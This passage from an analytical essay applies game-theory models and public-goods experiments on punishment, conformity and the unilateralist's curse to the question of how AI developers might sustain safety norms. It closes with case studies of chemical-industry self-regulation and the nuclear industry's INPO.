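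A committed quarter of a group can change the norm for everyone else because people judge what is normal from a limited number of recent encounters. Suppose that everyone outside the committed minority uses whichever name they heard most often in their last 11 meetings. If the minority is large enough, a few people will happen to hear the new name at least six times and switch, so others hear it more often and more of them switch too. In a large population with these rules, a committed minority of about 24 percent is just enough. If people remember only five meetings, 17 percent is enough. The 25 percent threshold therefore depends on how many recent encounters people draw on.

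The figure also varies among language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a similar naming game, then added agents committed to another name. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from a few percent to more than half, depending on the model and the name the group had adopted. The models favored some names from the start, and a group gives up a convention more easily when it goes against its members' inclinations.

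### When following the norm is expensive

Players in the naming game don't care which name wins, as long as they all use the same one. But an AI developer that skips a month of testing saves that month whatever its rivals do. This incentive should lower the number of refusers needed to break a safety norm and raise the number of committed followers needed to restore it.

Suppose that under the memory rule, developers look at the last 11 decisions they know of and drop the norm once four, rather than a majority, were violations. They return to it only when at least eight of the 11 were compliant.

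| Change | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| Replace one name with another | 24% |
| Bring down the costly norm | 9% |
| Restore the costly norm | 44% |

Nine percent is one company in an industry of eleven. The cutoff of four is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for AI companies, but any cutoff below a majority would produce the gap between the last two rows. The gap would reverse if a norm were a net benefit to the companies that followed it, as Amodei believes some safety practices are.

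Henrich and Boyd reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model, in which people copy both the behavior that earns the most and the behavior that is most common. Without punishment, a cooperative norm survives only if people give more than half the weight to what is common, even when nearly everyone already cooperates. They consider conformity that strong very unlikely, because it would stop useful new practices from spreading.

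The formula compares the earnings a player gives up by cooperating with the largest difference in earnings that the game allows, and without punishment the two are equal. If cooperating reduced earnings by only a tenth of that difference, conformity would need only about 9 percent of the weight. Habit and imitation might therefore sustain a norm that takes little effort to follow, such as publishing a safety report with each model, but they are much less likely to sustain one that requires months of delay.

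These models also assume that developers copy what they see others do, but a developer in a race may care more about whether it can still win. In the race model, the size of the minority mattered only within a narrow range of disaster probabilities.

### One release is enough

One developer can cause some harms even if no others imitate it. When any developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model, restraint by most of them doesn't stop one from publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each member of a group can take the same action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each has to judge whether the action would do more good than harm. Since their judgments contain errors, the person who most overestimates the benefit is the one who acts. The group therefore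 acts too often, even though nobody in it is selfish or reckless.

Suppose releasing a model would be harmful, and each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of misjudging this and releasing it. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Developers able to release | At least one does | At least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |

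For fifty developers to pose about the same risk as five, each would need an error rate of 0.2 percent instead of 2. Repeated decisions raise the risk in the same way as additional developers. If five developers with a 2 percent error rate each faced four such decisions a year, the chance of at least one harmful release that year would be 33 percent.

Developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they are likely to make the same mistakes rather than independent ones. If their judgments always agreed, the risk of a harmful release would stay at 2 percent however many developers there were. Differences in carefulness, by contrast, raise the risk. An average error rate of 2 percent among fifty developers could mean that 49 never release a harmful model and one certainly will, which would make the risk 100 percent.

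Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide, rather than act on their own judgment alone. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a modest version of this rule, under which a developer releases a model only if at least one other developer independently agrees that it is safe. With five developers, the rule cuts the risk from 10 percent to 0.4 percent. With fifty, the risk is still 26 percent, because a mistaken developer can more easily find another that shares its mistake. A majority vote would be much safer.

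A group that is too cautious, or that profits from secrecy, could also use such rules to block a release that would do good. And the rules correct only honest mistakes, because a developer that rejects the norm has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

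## When rivals punish each other

In peer punishment, a player pays to reduce one other player's earnings, so contributors can respond to a free rider without hurting one another. Someone who cared only about money would never do this in a single encounter, because they would lose the payment and any benefit from reforming the free rider would go to the people the free rider meets later. If everyone reasoned this way, free riders would have no reason to fear punishment, and contributions would fall as usual.

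### Ten rounds with fines and ten without

Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction with 112 students, who each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign each one up to ten punishment points. Every point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. The computer shuffled the order of the players on the screen, so nobody could follow another player's record from round to round.

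Some students stayed in the same group of four. For the others, the computer formed new groups each round, usually from a pool of 24. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

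In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as students could punish one another and dropped as soon as they no longer could. In the fixed groups, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two-thirds of the student's earnings for that round.

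When groups changed every round, punishment raised contributions but did not produce a common standard. The most common contribution in the last round was 15 tokens, and only 14 percent of students chose it. Frontier developers are more like the fixed groups, since the same few companies compete year after year and can learn what the others expect.

The changing groups are better evidence of why people punish. Those students paid to fine people they would probably never meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes a later experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which no two players met twice. Contributions fell over six rounds without punishment, then rose over six rounds with it. But average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because each fine costs both the punisher and the person fined.

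### How much a fine has to hurt

If each token spent on punishment destroys three of the free rider's tokens, the other players can cancel a gain of 12 by spending 4 between them. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied this ratio among 120 students, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four.

| Tokens destroyed per token spent | Total cost of cancelling the gain | Average contribution | Contributed nothing, last two rounds | Average earnings, last five rounds |
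|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | – | 4.7 | 79% | 21.1 |
| 1 | 12 | 8.1 | 40% | 22.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 11.8 | 23% | 25.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 15.9 | 2% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 17.0 | 6% | 29.1 |

Contributions fell over time when each token spent on punishment destroyed one of the target's, stayed roughly level when it destroyed two, and rose when it destroyed three or four. The weakest punishment may have failed because it used up what contributors gained by cooperating. Three contributors facing one free rider earn 24 each. If a token destroys only one, each contributor must spend 4 to cancel the free rider's gain, which leaves them with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed.

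Students also spent less on punishment when it was stronger. In the first five rounds, they bought 230 punishment points when each point destroyed one token, but only 70 when each destroyed four. The threshold of three is approximate, however, because only six groups played at each ratio and their results varied widely. At a ratio of one, average contributions ranged from 2.1 tokens in the lowest group to 15.6 in the highest.

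A fine of 12 tokens is enough if the free rider compares refusing with contributing. It isn't enough if onlookers copy whoever earns most, as they do in the evolutionary models, because the free rider still has 32 tokens after the fine and the contributors have less than 24. To end up level with the free rider, the three contributors must each spend 2.5 tokens if each token spent takes three from the free rider, for a total fine of 22.5. If each token spent takes only one, they must each spend 10, and all four players end with 14.

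### Choosing a group that punishes

The students in these experiments could not choose whether punishment was possible, but Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) gave participants that choice. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes their design and repeats the experiment on a larger scale. In each of 30 rounds, 12 participants chose between two groups that played the token game separately. Only one group let members spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

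Participants were reluctant to join the group with sanctions at first, but by the last round 93 percent of the 84 participants had chosen it. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned 51, while members of the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 42. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, five of which met all the team's criteria for a successful replication. The weakest result was in Oxford, where 64 percent chose the group with sanctions in the last round and did not earn significantly more than the others.

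This result is encouraging for voluntary agreements among AI developers, but each group in the experiment had its own pot, so anyone who avoided the sanctions also lost the benefit of the contributors' tokens. But a developer that stays outside a safety agreement still benefits from it. The group with sanctions also allowed rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what punishment would have done alone.

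In a larger group, more people can share the cost of imposing a fine, but each may have less reason to pay. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that punishment loses much, but not all, of its effect when each player's return shrinks as the group grows.

Suppose the token game had 40 players and the pot still returned 1.6 tokens in total for every token contributed, or 0.04 to each player. A free rider would gain 19.2 tokens by withholding 20. If each token spent on punishment destroyed three, one player could cancel that gain for 6.4 tokens, or the other 39 could split the cost at about 0.16 each. But if the free rider then contributed fully, each of the others would gain only 0.8 tokens per round, so a player who punished alone would need eight rounds to recover the cost. In the group of four, the fine costs 4 tokens and the free rider's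 full contribution then returns 8 per round to each of the others, so a lone punisher more than recovers the cost in one round.

### Leaving the punishing to others

Even when players gain from punishing violators, they gain more by letting others do it. A second-order free rider follows the norm but leaves the punishing to others. Sigmund explains how such players can undermine a norm that everyone seems to follow. While nobody violates it, they do exactly as well as the punishers. Whenever a violator appears, they do better, because they avoid the loss that punishers take to impose a fine. They gradually become more common, until too few punishers remain to deter violations.

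The decline can go unnoticed until it is nearly complete. Suppose each punisher spends 4 tokens to destroy 12 of each free rider's tokens. A free rider in a random group of four can then expect to lose 36 tokens times the share of punishers in the population. This exceeds the 12 tokens gained by free riding as long as more than a third of players are punishers. Free riding would therefore stay unprofitable if that share fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, but would become profitable if it fell slightly further.

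People may be less calculating about punishment than the theory assumes. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* tested this in a game with a single round of contributions and found that people inclined to free ride on contributions did not leave punishment to everyone else. But a single round gives people no time to learn that punishing is a losing strategy, and companies that review their spending every quarter would probably notice that it is.

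One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, a rule that *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) calls a metanorm. For example, when the United States asked its allies to stop supplying components for a Soviet gas pipeline, the allies refused to bear the cost. The United States then imposed sanctions on foreign companies that defied the ban.

Axelrod first simulated a norm without this remedy. In each generation, each of 20 players had four chances to cheat. Cheating earned a player 3 points and took 1 point from everyone else. Any player who saw it could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheater. Players differed in boldness (how much risk of being seen they would accept) and vengefulness (how likely they were to punish cheating they saw). Higher-scoring players left more copies of themselves in the next generation.

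Vengeful players soon made cheating a losing strategy. But punishing brought them no reward, so vengefulness declined and cheating returned. After 100 generations, two of the five runs had a great deal of cheating and almost no punishment, and Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse. When players could also take 9 points from anyone who saw cheating and ignored it, the norm held in all five runs.

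In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The metanorm fails because it first deters all cheating except the kind that almost nobody sees. A cheat gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, which puts the cheat 4 ahead. If all 19 others punish whatever they see, that lead disappears once each has a 2.4 percent chance of seeing the act. Players therefore cheat only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and ignoring such cheating is nearly as safe as doing it. If each of the 18 remaining players has a 1 percent chance of noticing that someone let a cheat go, the expected penalty is 1.6 points, while punishing the cheat means losing 2. Lenient players then do better, and vengefulness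 falls. It can also drift downward by chance during long periods without cheating, because being vengeful then makes no difference to anyone's score.

A million generations have no obvious counterpart in an industry as young as AI, so a norm that lasts for the first hundred might be good enough. However, Galan and Izquierdo also tried milder penalties for failing to punish, which they consider more realistic. When they cut these penalties to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly.

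Raising the temptation to cheat from 3 points to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm survived in almost all runs. More cheating took place in view of others, so players who ignored it ran a greater risk of punishment, and players kept punishing cheats. If AI developers behaved like this, regular small violations with small penalties would maintain enforcement better than years of apparent compliance. But the result depends on the assumption that players who punish cheats are equally willing to punish those who ignore cheating. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence of people doing this.

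### Hitting back

In most of these experiments, free riders could not respond to a fine. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let them respond. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

Retaliation makes punishment more expensive for a lone punisher in the group of four. Fining a free rider 12 tokens costs the punisher 4. If the free rider then spends 4 tokens to fine the punisher 12, the punisher has lost 16. If the free rider reforms at all, the punisher needs two rounds of their full contributions to recover that loss, compared with half a round without retaliation.

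*I Dare You to Punish Me* describes how exchanges of punishment can turn into vendettas. When players could punish several times, contributors at first spent the most on punishing defectors. Later, their spending no longer depended on who had contributed, and provocations mattered more. When players can punish but not retaliate, group earnings tend to improve over time, as players cooperate more and need fewer fines. Once players could retaliate, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no such improvement relative to games without punishment.

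Nikiforakis and Normann note that a small fraction of participants typically also fine people who contributed more than they did. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no sign of this in the first of several possible stages of punishment, and suggest it is mostly advance retaliation against people who seem likely to punish. In AI, a company that openly keeps the strictest standards might attract hostility from less careful companies even before it criticizes anyone.

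Punishment can also support a harmful norm. In the token game, a guaranteed fine of 13 tokens is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The same fine would make it just as worthwhile to throw away 12 tokens if the group imposed it on anyone who didn't. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this idea with a game in which contributions were inefficient for the group, and found that punishment still helped to enforce them.

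Companies could enforce speed in the same way, by mocking a rival that delays a launch or hiring away its impatient engineers. They might also punish openness by accident, because a company that publishes its safety incidents gives rivals more to criticize than one that stays silent. Criticism could then make companies more secretive without making them safer.

### What an AI company can do to a rival

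An AI company can punish a competitor by hiring its staff, criticizing it in public, refusing to work with it, or, if the company sells chips or cloud computing, refusing to supply it. It cannot deduct money from the competitor directly, but these options can be compared as in the token game, by how much each costs the punisher and how much damage it does per dollar spent.

Hiring engineers away from a rival that refuses safety norms may cost a company very little on balance, since it gains the engineers its rival loses. This works best if researchers care about safety, as Amodei says his recruits do, because they will then move for less than the rival would have to pay to keep them. But a rich rival can raise salaries in response and then try to recruit from its critics. If it attracts people who dislike restraint, losing the others may not hurt it much.

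Public criticism takes almost no effort, but the damage it does depends on who hears it. A refuser that sells to hospitals or banks could lose contracts, while one that gives its models away has few to lose. Customers may discount criticism from a competitor, much as Global Times dismissed the American calls for a slowdown. Criticism also tends to draw a reply, which may lower the public's trust in both companies.

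A company can also withhold partnerships, such as joint research, early access to its models, or a place for the rival's models on its platform. Each side loses whatever the arrangement was worth to it, so the penalty hurts a small developer that depends on a larger one far more than an established rival. Withholding safety techniques would be a poor penalty, because it would make a developer that already takes too few precautions even more dangerous.

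Refusing to supply chips or cloud computing is probably the only one of these penalties that could stop a large developer from training new models. It costs the supplier a sale, but if other customers are waiting for the same chips, the supplier loses little and does a lot of damage for each dollar lost. The targeted developer can avoid the penalty if it owns data centers or finds another supplier. Most developers can't impose this penalty at all, because they buy computing power rather than sell it. A supplier that also develops models could, but its obvious commercial motive would make its claim to be enforcing a safety norm hard to believe.

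A fixed penalty is less likely to deter a rich refuser than a poor one. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each penalty point took a tenth of the recipient's earnings, so a lone free rider with 44 tokens lost more than 12 if the three contributors each spent 1 token to assign one point. The harm from a chip shortage can also grow with a developer's size, since larger developers need more chips, but the harm from a hostile press release or the loss of ten engineers mostly does not.

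The race model suggests how large the penalties might have to be. When the prize is near and the chance of disaster is 60 percent, a lone unsafe developer earns 60 per round on average, compared with 50 if it were safe. A guaranteed penalty of a sixth of its expected earnings would cancel the gain. If the chance of disaster is only 10 percent, it earns 135 on average, and the penalty has to take 63 percent of that. The safe developers also have to impose the penalty before the race ends, because once the unsafe developer has won, they have no prize to draw on.

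Competition makes punishment more attractive in one respect, because a company that damages a rival may win its customers. Punishment could then be profitable even if the rival never changes its conduct, whereas the students who fined a free rider gained nothing from the free rider's loss. The prospect of profit makes second-order free riding less of a problem, but it gives companies the same reason to attack a careful rival as a reckless one. A company under attack may struggle to tell enforcement from ordinary competition, so it may have little reason to expect that complying would end the attack.

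Anger was the main motive for punishment in the laboratory, and it may be weaker in companies. In the public goods game that compared teams with individuals, the teams punished less. A board might decline to pay for a penalty that it expects to achieve little, even if most of its members think the refuser deserves it.

### When rivals act together

Punishment is most effective when several companies do it at once, but competition law limits this. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar prohibition. A company acting alone can usually choose whom to supply or work with, although a dominant company has less freedom. Competitors that agree to cut off a rival, or to press its suppliers to do so, risk taking part in an illegal boycott. They could also break the law by agreeing not to recruit one another's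 staff while they recruit from that rival.

Companies that jointly punish a rival may break antitrust law even if their cause is good. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing designers and manufacturers that boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs. The guild argued that copying was wrong, but the Court held that the boycott would have been unjustified even if copying had been illegal. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. These cases don't settle how a court would treat every AI safety agreement, and a shared testing standard is much easier to defend than a boycott. But companies could not count on a court accepting safety as a reason to exclude a competitor.

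In the token game, each token spent on punishment destroys three of the target's, so three contributors who jointly fine a refuser 12 tokens spend 1.33 each. If the law forbids them to coordinate, one of them may have to spend all 4, and each has a reason to wait for another to go first. A supplier that cuts off a refuser alone also loses its business to any supplier that doesn't follow, and the refuser still gets its chips.

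The companies have more freedom to act together when they ask the government to punish a rival than when they punish it themselves. American law generally protects competitors that jointly petition the government, even for measures that would hurt a rival.

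## When a common authority punishes

Companies that ask a government to fine a rival are asking for pool punishment, in which a common body imposes the penalties and its members fund it in advance. A village uses pool punishment when it hires a guard for its shared pasture. The guard costs money even in a year when nobody breaks the rules, whereas peer punishment uses resources only when somebody is punished. The advantage of advance payment is that it exposes second-order free riders, who follow the rules but don't help enforce them. When everyone follows a norm, nobody can tell who would have punished a violation, but the village can easily see who hasn't paid the guard and fine them too.

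### Paying for the police first

In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi published the first public goods experiment with punishment, which used a fund of this kind. Japanese students in groups of four could pay into the fund, and the money went towards a fine on whoever had contributed least to the group. The students who trusted others least were the most willing to pay. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of Americans and got the same main results. The Americans cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no fund, but the two nationalities did not clearly differ in how much they paid towards fines.

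*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares the two kinds of punishment in an evolutionary model. In the main example, players meet in groups of five. A player can contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides among the other four, or stay out and earn 1 for certain. Pool punishers pay 0.7 into a fund before they contribute. Each payment adds 0.7 to the fine on every free rider and, under a stricter rule, on everyone who contributes to the game but not to the fund.

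If players always copy whoever earns more and rarely try anything new, a population of 100 ends up with these shares of punishers in the long run:

| Punishment available | Non-punishers escape fines | Non-punishers are fined too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% | 100% |
| Peer only | 94% | 94% |
| Both | 95% peer, 0.3% pool | 100% pool |

The stricter rule makes almost no difference to peer punishment, under which second-order free riders stay hidden, but pool punishment depends on it entirely. Pool punishment is stable but lowers earnings. When everyone contributes, peer punishers earn 2 each and pool punishers earn 1.3, because the fund takes 35 percent even with nobody to fine.

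The fund can also fail if too many players refuse. A player who neither contributes nor pays into the fund saves 1.7 but is fined 0.7 for each player who pays into it. In a group of five, refusing is therefore a losing choice if at least three of the other four pay into the fund. The others still have a reason to keep paying if one player always refuses, but not if two do.

In the model, neither kind of punishment gets started unless players can stay out of the game. In a population of free riders everyone earns nothing, so players who stay out do better and their numbers grow. Contributors can then spread again, sometimes with punishers among them. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, only free riders remained. AI developers can't really stay out, since a company outside a safety agreement still benefits from it. The model therefore gives little reason to expect an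 AI industry to build its own enforcement body by imitation. It gives more reason for optimism about an existing body that can make everyone pay, as a government can through taxes.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model with 100 people in groups of five. In each round a player could stay out for €0.40 or join the game and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and shared it among those who had joined. Players could also pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that took €1 from each free rider for every player who had paid. After ten rounds, the police also fined contributors who hadn't paid for policing.

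In eight of the groups, players could also punish one another directly. Once non-payers faced fines, direct punishment fell almost to zero and free riding also fell. A majority of the group paid for the police in an average of 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds. But if all five players contributed and paid for the police, each earned €0.55 instead of €1.05. In the groups that had only the police, the new fines cut average earnings by about a third.

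The word "prefer" in the title overstates the result. The experimenters decided that the police would fine non-payers, and under that rule a player whose four partners all paid would have lost €4 by keeping €0.50. The experiment shows that people keep paying for enforcement once refusal is punished, but it doesn't show that they would vote for such a rule.

Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings, so the loss of a third isn't an estimate for AI either. A regulator that cost $200 million a year would take 0.2 percent of an industry's $100 billion annual revenue, though complying with its rules might cost the companies far more.

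The order of fines also matters when a fund has little money. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, gave players of the token game 9 extra tokens each round, which they could pay into a punishment fund. When each token in the fund removed one token from the player being fined, contributions were high only if non-funders were fined before free riders. Fining free riders first used up the money, so non-funders escaped and the fund stayed small. When each token removed three, the order no longer mattered.

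In this game, a player who refuses both payments gains 21 tokens, 12 by not paying into the pot and 9 by not paying into the fund. If the other three pay in full, they can destroy 27 of the refuser's tokens, which is enough to make refusing a loss. If two players refuse, the other two can destroy only 18 tokens between both refusers, unless each token in the fund destroys three. This suggests that an AI regulator should secure its budget before taking on a rich company. Companies can't easily withhold their taxes, but they can lobby to cut the regulator's funding, which has much the same effect.

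### Slowing unsafe developers down

In a race for a huge prize, losing speed matters more than paying a fine. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore extended the race model with penalties that slow unsafe developers down. A punishing developer always works safely. Whenever its rival has been unsafe, it slows the rival in the next round but loses some of its own speed in doing so. It might slow the rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it.

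In the earlier example, the near prize is 100 steps away and the speed advantage is 1.5. If the punisher gives up its whole step to take one step from its rival, the punisher stands still and the rival moves half a step per round. The rival still wins, but after about 198 rounds instead of 67, so its prize is worth about 50 per round instead of 150. Safety then has the long-run advantage once the disaster probability reaches 60 percent, down from 78 percent. If each side loses 1.5 steps or more, neither finishes, and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

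Han and colleagues conclude that strong punishment can help even when it harms the punisher as much as the target. This result is fragile because it depends on delay making the prize less valuable, which would hardly matter to a developer that cares only about winning. It also depends on punishers earning their payoffs in other races, against safe rivals. In a single race that includes everyone, a punisher that stops advancing loses the prize to a rival.

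Punishment is far more powerful when it slows the punisher only a little. If punishing slows a safe developer by 0.3 steps per round and its unsafe rival by one, the safe developer moves 0.7 steps per round, the rival moves 0.5, and the safe developer wins. Safety then has the advantage at any disaster probability, even in the "innovation zone" below 33 percent, where developers as a group earn more from unsafe work. Han and colleagues call this suppression of profitable risk-taking "over-regulation."

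As before, this counts only what developers earn. Suppose that each unsafe developer has a 10 percent chance of disaster and that its disaster also harms outsiders. Over their 67-round race, two unsafe developers together earn about 2,300 more than two safe ones would in the same time, and they cause 0.2 disasters on average. If each disaster costs outsiders more than about 11,700, slightly more than the prize, the suppressed risk-taking would have done more harm than good. Over-regulation is a reasonable worry for a product that might fail and embarrass its maker, but it is a much weaker objection to penalties for work that could help cause a pandemic.

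Rewards avoid the problem. A rewarding developer works safely and speeds up a rival that does the same, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If it gives up 1.5 steps to add three to the rival's speed, rewarding developers have the advantage over unsafe ones when the probability of disaster is above 44 percent. But safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better still, so rewarders stay rare, and once they are gone unsafe work can return. Han and colleagues found that punishment usually reduced unsafe work more, except when rewards slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot. They recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high.

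The model has only two developers in each race, so a safe developer facing an unsafe one has nobody to reward. In a race of three, two safe developers could each give up 0.3 steps per round to speed the other up by one step. Both would then move 1.7 steps per round and beat an unsafe rival moving 1.5. Rewards could therefore work against a refuser without slowing it down, provided that the safe developers were willing to help each other.

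### Punishing only broken promises

Penalizing only developers that break a promise to be safe is another way to avoid over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), each pair of developers decides before the race whether to make such a promise. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and making it slightly lowers a developer's payoff. If one then works unsafely, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down.

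The scheme does not leave a refuser with an advantage, however, because a developer that was willing to promise also works unsafely if its rival refuses. If the probability of disaster is 60 percent, the two then earn 30 each per round, while two developers that keep their promises earn about 50 each. Without the scheme, the refuser would have earned 60 against a safe rival. Copying a refuser is therefore unattractive whenever the probability of disaster is above 33 percent, because two safe developers then earn more than two unsafe ones.

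The table compares the schemes when the prize is near and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The thresholds follow from the models' payoffs, excluding the small cost of promising.

| Scheme | Safe strategy has the advantage above |
|---|---|
| No penalties or rewards | 78% |
| Punisher loses 1 step, target loses 1 | 60% |
| Rewarder loses 1.5 steps, target gains 3 | 44% |
| Mutual promises, no safety work for refusers' rivals | 33% |
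| Punisher loses 0.3 steps, target loses 1 | Any probability |

In simulations with 100 developers, refusers dominated when the risk was low, developers that promised and punished dominated at intermediate risks, and most developers worked safely without promising when the risk was high. When punishment was inefficient, some developers also promised and cheated. The outcomes were similar when an institution did the punishing. An institution that slowed all unsafe developers, whether or not they had promised anything, again suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low.

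The scheme's treatment of refusers is dangerous outside the model. It deters refusal by making the refuser's rivals unsafe too, and that same reaction could unravel a safety norm. When developers race in pairs, the damage is limited to the refuser's own races. If ten of 100 developers always refuse, about 19 percent of randomly formed pairs include a refuser and so race unsafely. If five developers had to agree in each race, 42 percent of races would be unsafe, and if all 100 were in one race, nobody would work safely. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work, although those are the agreements that matter for frontier AI.

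### The chemical industry's program without penalties

Chemical companies tried self-regulation without real penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care and required its members to join. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that one of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove without an iron fist. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but a decade after the program began, it had never done so for that reason.

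King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates show members improving more slowly, but that difference was not significant when King and Lenox gave each company its own baseline. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so polluters did not bring everybody's standards down, but the program seems to have done little to make its dirtier members catch up.

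King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more honestly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the companies that joined may also have found it harder to cut pollution anyway. They corrected for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and still found no reduction. In several of their estimates, membership raised the toxicity of a plant's air pollution, relative to its size, by 7 to 9 percent.

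The program's record on accidents looks much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. Another method gave 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent on the same baseline. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate is evidence against the view that a code without penalties is only public relations.

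One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Companies may follow a voluntary code when it also protects them. If so, an AI code without penalties could improve security against model theft, which every developer wants to prevent, but do little about harms to other people.

The program made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. An inspector's report may change little if a company that does badly faces no consequences.

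A shared label can even protect careless companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed its new institution. This helped careful companies, but it also gave them less reason to care what the careless ones did.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes very poor safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, and treats INPO as a powerful cause of the change. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could end the business for all the utilities.

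INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. It relied instead on frequent inspections and growing pressure. By 2011 its teams were visiting 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO followed up on poor results and, if management didn't respond, took the matter to the company's board, which sometimes replaced the executives. Poor ratings also raised a plant's insurance premiums. Some utilities challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

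The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant reinforced this pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment to the commission, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Two cases are few, but utilities knew that defying INPO could lead to a shutdown, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked at most losing its membership.

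Lochbaum, an engineer who long monitored the industry for critics of nuclear power, doubts that INPO worked so well. INPO's standards were stricter than the commission's, so any plant that fell below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. Lochbaum (2008) lists eight such plants, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, and concludes that INPO failed repeatedly. The list shows that INPO could not turn every failing plant around, but because INPO's reports were confidential, we can't tell from the list how often it succeeded.

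That secrecy is a problem in itself. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the commission's own assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the commission had failed to address problems INPO had raised, and accused the commission of keeping the reports from the public, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. A regulator can rely so heavily on an industry body that it stops doing its own job.

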